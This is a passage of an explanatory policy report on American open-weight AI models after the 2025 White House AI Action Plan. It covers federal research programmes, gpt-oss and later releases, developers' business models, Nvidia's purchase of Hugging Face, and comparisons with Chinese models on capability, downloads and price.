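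Nvidia tied the pledge to the Genesis Mission and did not mention NAIRR. It had earlier contributed $30 million in technology to the NAIRR pilot over two years, according to CoinGeek's *Nvidia, US National Science Foundation team up to improve AI innovation*. That is $15 million a year, compared with $200 million a year under the new pledge.

The administration arguably deserves credit for the substance of its second recommendation, which was to bring more private computing, models and data to researchers, although it had asked for this to happen through NAIRR. The change of program matters for open models because Genesis directs its resources to national science challenges that the government chose, whereas NAIRR has supported work on subjects as varied as crop pests and knots. An academic who wants to study language models for their own sake therefore has a better chance of support from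 NAIRR. Credits from OpenAI or Anthropic presumably pay mostly for the use of closed models, which researchers can query but whose internals they cannot examine.

### The missing research plan

The National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan sets out the White House's priorities for federal AI research. The Obama administration wrote the first version in 2016, and the first Trump administration updated it in 2019. In *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI*, Castro (2019) welcomed the update as a way to keep federally funded research focused on the advances that matter most for the economy, society and national security. The Biden administration published another version in 2023.

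OSTP had already asked the public for ideas for a new version in April 2025, and the White House hinted at its content in the Action Plan. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) picked out two of these hints: theoretical, computational and experimental research to make AI more capable, and fundamental advances in interpretability (understanding how models work inside), control and robustness. Researchers need a model's weights for much of the interpretability work, so the new plan would have been a natural place to explain how much open models matter to federal research.

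There is no sign that OSTP published the research plan. OSTP's list of releases on the White House website has no such document between 22 May and 29 October 2026, and the Wilson Center's auditors do not mention one. OSTP's director expected agencies to carry out the Action Plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, so the plan should have been out by July 2026.

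Instead, OSTP's director published a report on renewing American science in July 2026, and the White House released a National Security Science and Technology Strategy in August. According to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*, the August strategy makes AI one of 14 priority technologies and lists foundation models (large general-purpose models) among the AI priorities. OSTP and the National Security Council are to follow it with more detailed plans for particular technologies, so an AI research plan may still appear.

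Federal research spending evidently continued without the plan, and Genesis now sets many of the priorities in practice, but there is still no decision about open models. The August strategy would support one, since it tells agencies to take on more of the burden where companies have less reason to invest. Lambert complained that companies gain little from releasing open models, and they gain even less from publishing the training data. By that reasoning, fully open models are a good candidate for public money.

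### NTIA's meetings

The last recommendation gave NTIA the job of holding meetings to help smaller businesses adopt open models. NTIA was a sensible choice because it had run the 2024 study of open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* also made this connection. The White House did not explain what the meetings would do. A small company that wants to run its own model has to choose one, check its licence, find hardware and hire someone to maintain it, so the meetings could have produced shared guidance or introduced companies to people who do this work.

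Lambert was surprised to find the item in the plan and thought it would be hard to carry out but valuable if it worked. He saw it as a way to build demand, since wider business use would give investors a reason to fund the next open model.

NTIA does not appear to have held the meetings. The nearest event in its public notices is a listening session that NTIA (2026) announced in March, on using AI in the radio networks that connect mobile phones. That session was part of a fund for wireless equipment and did not concern open models. Officials may have met businesses privately, but private meetings would do little for the thousands of small companies the White House wanted to reach.

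This was probably the cheapest of the five measures, and the only one aimed specifically at open models. Its result, more than any other, makes the White House's support for open models look weak. But price and quality probably affect which models small businesses use more than a few meetings in Washington would have.

### The award to Ai2 and the problem of small allocations

The federal government's most direct support for open models was not part of the five measures. On 14 August 2025, three weeks after the Action Plan, NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2, the maker of OLMo, to build fully open models for scientific research. NSF would contribute $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. Nvidia described the award as in line with the Action Plan and said that research teams at four public universities, in Washington state, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico, share in the work.

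When the plan came out, NSF promised a series of major initiatives. But the award came three weeks later, and agencies take much longer than that to arrange a grant of this size, so the plan almost certainly did not prompt it. At most, the White House can claim to have let the award go ahead while proposing deep cuts to other parts of NSF.

The award matters because of Lambert's objection that NAIRR's many small allocations cannot train one strong model. DeepSeek, for example, reported that the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. That is somewhat more than the startup in the earlier example would use, and it excludes all the experiments that preceded the run. Those hours would give each of 600 research teams one GPU for a little over six months.

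The teams could not easily pool their shares, either. Chips that train one model have to exchange results after almost every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Groups have trained smaller models on scattered machines over the internet, but that is slower and has not produced a model that matches the best.

Lambert's objection is right about training, and NSF's own examples support it. They include specialised models and tests of existing ones, but no general-purpose language model that could compete with DeepSeek's. Small allocations are still useful, because one GPU for six months is enough to fine-tune a modest model or study how it fails, provided that someone else has trained and published a good one. NAIRR and the Ai2 award therefore depend on each other. Ai2 can concentrate its money on a few models, and hundreds of teams can then work on them.

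Ai2's $152 million award can pay for models that are useful to science but not for models that match the best. At the illustrative long-contract price of $2 per GPU-hour, the award would rent about 2,900 GPUs for three years if Ai2 spent all of it on computing, but it also has to pay staff. DeepSeek trained V3 at roughly that scale in 2024. By 2026 the leading companies were using clusters of tens of thousands of chips or more.

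Larger concentrations of public computing power exist. Nvidia is helping the Energy Department build its largest supercomputer for science at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. In October 2026 more than 14 universities in ten southeastern states formed a consortium to build and share large machines, and Georgia announced a $1 billion investment in scientific computing with universities and companies. Any of these might be large enough to train a good open model, but their managers would have to give one project a big share of the machine for months and turn other researchers away. A national research plan could have settled that sort of choice.

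In July 2026, a year after the Action Plan, 25 technology companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers to widen access to computing power and to invest in shared training assets such as datasets and evaluation frameworks (Ergocun 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents them out, so both have a commercial interest in the first request. The second deserves more attention than it has had, because every team can train on the same dataset, while a GPU-hour can be used only once. Lambert's objection therefore does not apply to public money spent on open training data.

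## gpt-oss and other American open-weight releases

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, thirteen days after the White House published the Action Plan. OpenAI linked the models to the plan, although it had announced the project months earlier. Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon, Ai2 and several startups have since released open-weight models, most of them to help sell other products. Of all these models, only Ai2's Olmo models received federal grant money.

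### The design of gpt-oss

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion weights and the smaller one 20.9 billion. Both have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the weights for each token. Each of the 36 layers in gpt-oss-120b contains 128 small networks, called experts. For every token, a component called the router scores all 128 and combines the outputs of the four with the highest scores, with higher scores counting for more. The model uses only 5.1 billion weights, about 4% of the total, for each token. The smaller model selects four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and uses 3.6 billion weights per token.

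Each token may need different experts, so a computer has to hold the whole model in memory. The total number of weights therefore determines how much memory a user needs, while the number of active weights largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

Developers often store weights as 16-bit numbers, which would make gpt-oss-120b about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored the experts' weights, more than 90% of the total, in a format called MXFP4. Each weight gets four bits and every group of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scaling factor, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. This shrinks the file to about 65 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Rounding weights this coarsely can make a model less accurate, so OpenAI ran the later stages of training with the weights already in the compressed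 format.

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and programming. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, nearly as many as the hypothetical startup would use by renting 1,000 GPUs for 90 days. At the illustrative forward price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $5 million, a small sum for OpenAI. The estimate excludes staff and earlier experiments.

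OpenAI then trained both as reasoning models, like R1, with methods similar to those it had used for its closed model o3. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high with a sentence in the model's standing instructions. Higher effort produces a longer chain of reasoning, which takes more time and money. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that OpenAI reported in August 2025. The models had no web search or code tools on the first three tests.

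| Test | gpt-oss-120b, low effort | Medium | High | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 | 60.7 |
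| MMMLU (general knowledge in 14 languages) | 74.1 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 75.7 |

The smaller model nearly matches the larger one at mathematics, where long reasoning helps most, but trails it on science questions that depend on remembered facts.

OpenAI compared the models with o3-mini and o4-mini, the small closed reasoning models it had released in January and April 2025. Its launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), reports that gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini at competition programming, general problem solving and tool use, and did better on health questions and competition mathematics. The model card claims only that the model surpassed o3-mini and approached o4-mini. The multilingual test supports this more cautious claim, with gpt-oss-120b scoring 81.3%, against 80.7% for o3-mini, 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3.

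gpt-oss-120b scored slightly below even o3-mini in Swahili and Yoruba, an awkward weakness in a model that OpenAI wanted foreign governments to build on. Still, in August 2025 anyone with one good GPU could run a model only slightly weaker than one OpenAI was selling.

OpenAI released both models under Apache 2.0, the licence Ai2 had used for OLMo 2, along with a short usage policy. It published the tokenizer and code for running the models. It only outlined the training data and did not release it, so the models are open-weight but not open-source. It also withheld the versions it had fine-tuned on biology and hacking to find out how much harm an attacker could do with them.

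OpenAI made the gpt-oss models' full chain of thought visible and did not train it to look acceptable, so that researchers could practise spotting misbehaviour in it.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its best models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, the new flagship it released two days after gpt-oss. The open models handle only text, and OpenAI directed developers who wanted images or built-in tools to its paid API.

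### Whether the plan caused the release

In its statement on the day of the release, OpenAI wrote that its open-weight models were "designed to meet that moment", meaning the Action Plan. The dates show that the project was much older:

- On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history over open source.
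- By early April, OpenAI was asking developers for advice on an open model that it promised "in months", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*.
- On 11 July, Altman postponed the release, which OpenAI had planned for the following week, to allow more safety tests before a step that the company could not undo.
- On 23 July the White House published the Action Plan, and on 5 August OpenAI released the models.

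The plan cannot have caused the release, because OpenAI had originally scheduled the models to come out before it. At most, OpenAI was responding to the policy it expected, since the White House had been asking for comments on open-source AI since February, but this seems a weak explanation because OpenAI's submission asked for little on open models. Competition from DeepSeek is a better explanation. PYMNTS linked the decision to the growing popularity of open models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, and Altman made his remark on Reddit while R1 was front-page news.

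The plan did give OpenAI a patriotic way to present the release. In the same statement, OpenAI described AI models as a form of soft power and said that undecided countries would have an incentive to build on "democratic AI". It planned to offer the models through its nonprofit's grants and through OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping allied governments build AI infrastructure. It also mentioned users whose data cannot leave the country and smaller organisations that cannot afford closed models.

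OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release gpt-oss. The models work with the same programming interface as its paid ones, so a developer who starts on gpt-oss can easily switch to a paid model. The release gave OpenAI a new sales channel too. PYMNTS reported in April that OpenAI's models were available only through Microsoft's cloud. Because anyone may host gpt-oss, Amazon could offer OpenAI's models to its cloud customers for the first time, as it announced in *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS*.

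As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose open model to succeed gpt-oss. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from the originals to classify harmful content. The models OpenAI announced between late September and early November 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, are closed. In August 2026 the company was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of the chip it had designed, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

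Even a good release loses its value as a standard if its maker doesn't update it, and by June 2026 gpt-oss-120b was well behind. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 33 points on its index that month, against 61 for the best closed model, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*.

### The releases that followed

Other American developers have published larger models. This table lists the main model in each family, with the weights in billions.

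| Developer and model | Released | Total weights | Active weights | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 | 5.1 | Apache 2.0 |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 | 32 | Apache 2.0, with training data and code |
| Google, Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 | 31 | Apache 2.0 |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 | 55 | Free download, with training recipes and much of the data |
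| Reflection AI, Beam | October 2026 | 501 | 23 | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 | 42 | Meta's licence, with limits on large companies that host it |
| Amazon, Ergo | December 2026 | 1,100 | 55 | Amazon's licence, which allows commercial use |

The lead among American open-weight models changed several times in 2026. In June, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 48 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Gemma 4 31B at 39 and Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Super at 36. Meta claimed the lead in October, and Amazon reported in December that Ergo beat every other American open-weight model on seven coding benchmarks. None of them clearly overtook the best Chinese models. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 54 on the June index, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on three of the benchmarks Amazon reported.

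Smaller companies also released open-weight models. Arcee AI bet much of its remaining cash on a 33-day training run, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* (August 2026). The article also names two other startups with new open-weight models in July 2026, Poolside (Laguna S 2.1) and Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling).

### Who pays for a free model

Lambert argued in 2025 that companies gain little from releasing strong open models. That is true of a company that sells only the model, but much less true of one that sells what people need to run it.

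Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to release open models, because whoever downloads a large model has to buy or rent chips to run it, and Nvidia supplies most of those. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Open Models To Power High-Efficiency Agentic AI* describes the free models as a bet that demand for Nvidia's hardware and software will grow as people use more AI. Nvidia can therefore give away more than most developers do. Besides the weights, it publishes training data and the technical reports that others would need to recreate the models. The Nemotron 3 family starts with Nano, which has 30 billion weights. Nvidia had expected to release Ultra, the largest, early in 2026, but it came out in June.

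Nvidia also designed Ultra to show off its chips. It offers one compressed version that runs on three generations of its GPUs and reports up to five times the speed of comparable open models. In Nvidia's own tests, Ultra scored 82% on following instructions, against 74% to 78% for three Chinese models, but 54% on command-line work, against 67% for Kimi K2.6.

By August 2026, Nvidia had also invested large sums in Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab. Some of this money returns to Nvidia through demand for its chips. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) reported that Reflection had signed contracts worth more than $7 billion with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, securing access to Nvidia's GB300 chips until 2029.

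Amazon mostly sells hosting. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. A company that sends a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back would pay $1,600. To run Ergo on its own, the company would need at least four GB300 chips, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, or about 2,920 GPU-hours a month. That would save money only if each chip rented for less than 55 cents an hour, far below the going rate.

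Most customers will therefore pay someone to host Ergo even though the weights are free. Amazon hopes to be that host and runs Ergo on its own Trainium chips at more than 400 tokens a second. Publishing the weights still helps Amazon win customers, because a bank that builds on Ergo can move the model to its own machines if Amazon raises the price. Amazon also benefits from hosting other companies' open models, as it did with gpt-oss.

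Google has a cloud business too, but Gemma is mainly a way to attract developers. The four models it released in April 2026 are small enough to run on phones, laptops or a single GPU. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes a fifth, a 12-billion-weight model for laptops released in June. Android developers can use the smallest models to build apps that should later work with Gemini Nano 4, the model Google plans to put on phones, according to Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use*. Google keeps its larger Gemini models closed.

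Developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times since February 2024 and made over 100,000 variants, according to Techzine's *Google lanceert Gemma 4 met een breed licentiemodel*. Google had attached stricter conditions to earlier versions but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 after developers complained. At release, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model ranked third among open models on Arena, where users compare answers and vote.

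Meta earns its money from advertising. TechTarget's *With Llama 4, Meta ups stakes in open model race* explains that small businesses adapted Llama for marketing and online sales on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and that this was worth more to Meta than selling the models. But Meta became less open after releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. On 30 July, a week after the Action Plan, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in the family that replaced Llama, as a closed model.

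Meta then partly reversed this change. It published the smaller Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and an open version of Muse Spark on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The open version of Muse Spark can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers working together.

Meta's licence for Muse Spark requires a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model through an interface, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek's licence has no such limit. Meta wants developers to use Muse Spark freely, but it does not want Amazon or Google to collect the hosting fees on a model that Meta paid to train.

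Startups such as Reflection AI depend on investors. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in 2024, and it has raised about $4.7 billion, according to Mynavi News. It introduced its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 (CNA, *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*). By 16 October it had published the model's weights and the recipes for the later stages of training (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*).

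Beam is an example of what this money buys. Reflection used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks on reinforcement learning alone, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its grades. That is about 7 million GPU-hours, more than three times as many as the training run for gpt-oss-120b used, and the chips were much faster. Beam's scores were still rising when the company stopped. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Beam scored 80.1 on a test of command-line work, close to the 81.0 of GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but well below the 90.6 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

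Reflection has to earn that money back from a model it gives away. It is targeting businesses that want a non-Chinese open model and governments that want AI under their own control. Investors may be patient for a few years, but they will want to see Reflection win those customers.

Ai2, a nonprofit, has no product to sell and relies on grants and donations, including the award from NSF and Nvidia. It also publishes more than any other developer. In November 2025, with *Olmo 3*, it released the whole record of how it built the models, so that researchers can trace the models' behaviour back to the training data.

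Ai2 has also turned to models that researchers can afford to train. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, a set of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. According to *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2 also published the training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at different points in training. With these, a team on a small NAIRR allocation could study how a language model acquires its abilities, which it cannot do with a finished model such as Ergo.

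### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, where nearly all of these developers publish their weights, for about $12.93 billion (Huang 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the site had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models. The deal is Nvidia's second largest, after its $20 billion purchase of assets from the chip company Groq.

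Hugging Face approached Nvidia first. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company needed more resources and scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. He also said it had used Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model to deal with a break-in that summer, which he saw as a reason to support open models more strongly. Nvidia therefore gains from Chinese open models as well as American ones.

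Nvidia makes the chips, trains some of the models and invests in other developers, and the purchase would also give it ownership of the site where they all compete. It already has more than 500 models and 250 datasets there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, cloud company and type of chip, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it.

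Nvidia has good reason to keep that promise for models, since a popular model increases demand for its chips no matter who trained it. Chips are the greater worry, because AMD, Google and Amazon all make rivals to Nvidia's GPUs, and developers often choose whatever works on the first try. Nvidia could gain an advantage without banning anything by making sure that new features work on its own hardware first.

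The White House left the site's ownership out of the Action Plan, although a change in the site's rules could affect open-model developers more than any of the plan's five recommended actions. The federal government's best opportunity to influence who owns the site is antitrust review, which large American mergers have to go through.

### Which releases trace back to Washington

The NSF award gives Olmo the most direct link to federal action, though not to the Action Plan. Olmo 3 came out three months after the award, so Ai2 had probably done much of the work already. Federal money is more likely to have helped with the 2026 releases.

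In March 2026 the US government brokered a deal for Reflection AI to help South Korea build its own AI systems, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. Officials plan more such deals to keep Chinese technology from spreading, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026).

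Reflection had chosen open models and raised $2 billion before the deal, so the federal government did not cause Beam. But a company with a free model most needs a government customer, and South Korea has an obvious reason to prefer weights it can keep. The deal fits the plan's geostrategic argument better than anything agencies did under the open-model heading, even though it came through export diplomacy.

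The evidence does not connect any of the other releases to federal action. Google, Meta and Nvidia were all publishing open weights before the plan, and Meta became more cautious in the week after it. Amazon has a cloud business to protect, and Chinese models were already popular with American companies when it released Ergo. The tax break for AI training costs may have helped all of them, but it applies equally to closed models.

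The administration may deserve some credit for these releases, because it had made clear that it would let developers decide whether to publish their models. Few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an open model if they expected a ban before they finished it. Nobody can measure this effect, and Chinese competition probably explains more, since it threatened the business of every company in the table, while the policy only removed a possible obstacle.

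## American and Chinese open models compared: capability, price and use

The White House wanted the United States to have leading open models. By December 2026 the country had several strong ones, but the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Developers also downloaded and built on Chinese open models far more than American ones. The American successes were narrower, mainly the unusual popularity of OpenAI's gpt-oss models among models of their size. Every measure used in these comparisons has weaknesses, but China leads by a wide margin on most of them.

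### Measuring the lag

A lag turns a difference in test scores into a length of time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it with an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. For Kimi K3.1 Pro the steps are:

1. Take the open model's score, which is 337.
2. Find the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. This was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026.
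3. Count the days since then. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 64 days later, and by 3 December the count had reached 93.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. A closed model, Claude Fable 5, first reached that level on 9 June, so on 3 December Ergo was 177 days, or about six months, behind the best public closed models. By the same measure, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind.

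A lag measured in days grows daily until a better open model comes out, so it looks shortest just after a big open release. It also depends on when closed models come out, because the best closed score rises in jumps. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro and 45 more than Ergo. Ergo trailed by about one and a half times as many points as Kimi, but almost twice as many days.

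### Why the figures differ

Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's own index of general ability. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It recalculated every score many times from random samples of the test results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months.

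The measured gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are kept secret. Epoch AI suspects that open-model developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. If so, public tests understate the gap.

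Skills differ as well. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the lag in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months, and the two ends come from different tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June:

- On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.
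- In simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. One of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI gave the network result less weight because it had few networks to test on. When a model stalled on one, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

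CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated the same model that month. It also found the model comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but in general ability it found the model comparable to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025.

By October, open models' lag in hacking was near the top of AISI's range. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A likely reason is that in April two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI had warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

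All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public, or at least outside testers, could use. Companies do not always release their best models, and outsiders cannot tell how far ahead the unreleased ones are. Both government bodies tested Chinese models to find out how good open models were at hacking. AISI chose two models as candidates for the best open-weight model, and neither was American.

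### Downloads

Nobody has a complete count of who uses open models, because developers lose track of the weights once people copy them. Hugging Face's download counts are the usual substitute. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on the site and grouped them by the country where their developers are headquartered. The table shows total downloads since November 2023, in millions.

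| Origin | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 97 | 1,150 | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 | 723 | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 | 163 | 2.5 times |

Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025, around the week the White House published the Action Plan. The Chinese lead then grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million in about seven months. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of it, with 942 million downloads by March 2026.

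Those totals are a poor measure of how much the models are used. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every hour adds 24 downloads a day. A company that copies a large model once and serves a million customers with it adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads. By May 2026, Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion weights, had 108 million downloads, slightly more than gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b combined.

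*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal download records, with duplicates removed, to study every kind of model on the site, including image generators. It reached many of the same conclusions as Lambert and Brand.

Lambert and Brand tried to correct for size by dividing a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. American models do best on this measure. Six months after its release, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 11 times as many after two months. Two well-regarded Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, stayed below the tenth-placed model throughout. Both gpt-oss models led their size classes in total downloads, but DeepSeek had almost half of all downloads of the very largest models, and Qwen dominated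 the smallest.

Fine-tuned copies are better evidence of real use, since someone had to work to make them. In February 2026, 70% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. Qwen alone accounted for 69%, while Meta's Llama had 11%, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024.

The White House had named academic research as an area where open models could become the global standard. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the models that appear in research papers, and by its figures Qwen is the closest to a standard. Among papers that relied on a single model family, 22% used Qwen, 1.9% used Google's Gemma and 0.7% used gpt-oss. Chinese models made up about 60% of all open-weight use in these papers.

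### Token counts and the use that nobody sees

The routing service OpenRouter provides a more direct measure of activity. Developers use it to send requests to models from many companies through a single connection, and it counts the tokens each model processes. Using its figures for the ten most popular open models each month, Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

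In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) took the figure from a report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they use a router to compare models and prices. Companies that contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic are not counted.

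Open models' share of tokens also overstates their share of revenue, because they cost less to use. Suppose Americans sent 100 tokens through OpenRouter, 60 to open models at one cent each and 40 to closed models at 30 cents each. The closed models would bring in $12 and the open ones 60 cents, less than 5% of the total. If closed models cost ten times as much instead of 30 times, the open models' share would be 13%.

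The chairmen thought that data from routers could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs a model on its own machines sends no tokens through OpenRouter and gets no bill. Hugging Face records at most a few downloads by such a company. Companies can also bypass routers by buying directly from a host such as Fireworks, which was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

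A third route is even harder to see, because companies can build their own products on Chinese models. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, so people who used Composer 2 were relying on Moonshot's work whether or not they knew it.

The share of American AI use that depends on Chinese models is therefore unknown and could be well above or below OpenRouter's figure. The ranking among open models is more reliable, because self-hosted use is missing for American open models as well as Chinese ones.

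### Price

The House chairmen reported that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy access through an interface. They did not estimate the cost of running open models on private machines.

A thirtyfold price gap between American and Chinese models is far from typical. AISI calculated the cost of its hacking tests at the developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. The Claude models were therefore less than twice as expensive as GLM-5.2 but about 71 times as expensive as DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was also weaker, and in AISI's main network test it did worse than a mid-range Claude model that was seven months older.

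Cost per completed task is a better guide than price per token, because a model with cheaper tokens may need many more of them to finish the job. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a ratio of about 2.5. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a ratio of about 45. The savings can be very large on easy, repetitive work, but they are much smaller for a company that needs nearly the best open model.

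Open models are cheap partly because hosts compete to sell them. Anyone with enough chips can sell a published model if its licence allows it. Customers get the same model from every host and can switch easily, which pushes the price down towards the cost of chips and electricity. Hosts also don't have to recover the cost of training, because they didn't pay it. By contrast, only Anthropic and the cloud companies it has contracts with can sell Claude, so its price can include a margin to pay for training the next model.

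This advantage comes from publishing the weights and has little to do with China, since hosts could sell an American open model of the same size and design at about the same price. Meta gave up some of the benefit through its licence terms for Muse Spark.

Competition among hosts matters more as models get bigger. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz, and promised to publish them at the end of the month. K3 has about four times as many weights as DeepSeek's R1, so very few of the people who could legally download it have the hardware to run it.

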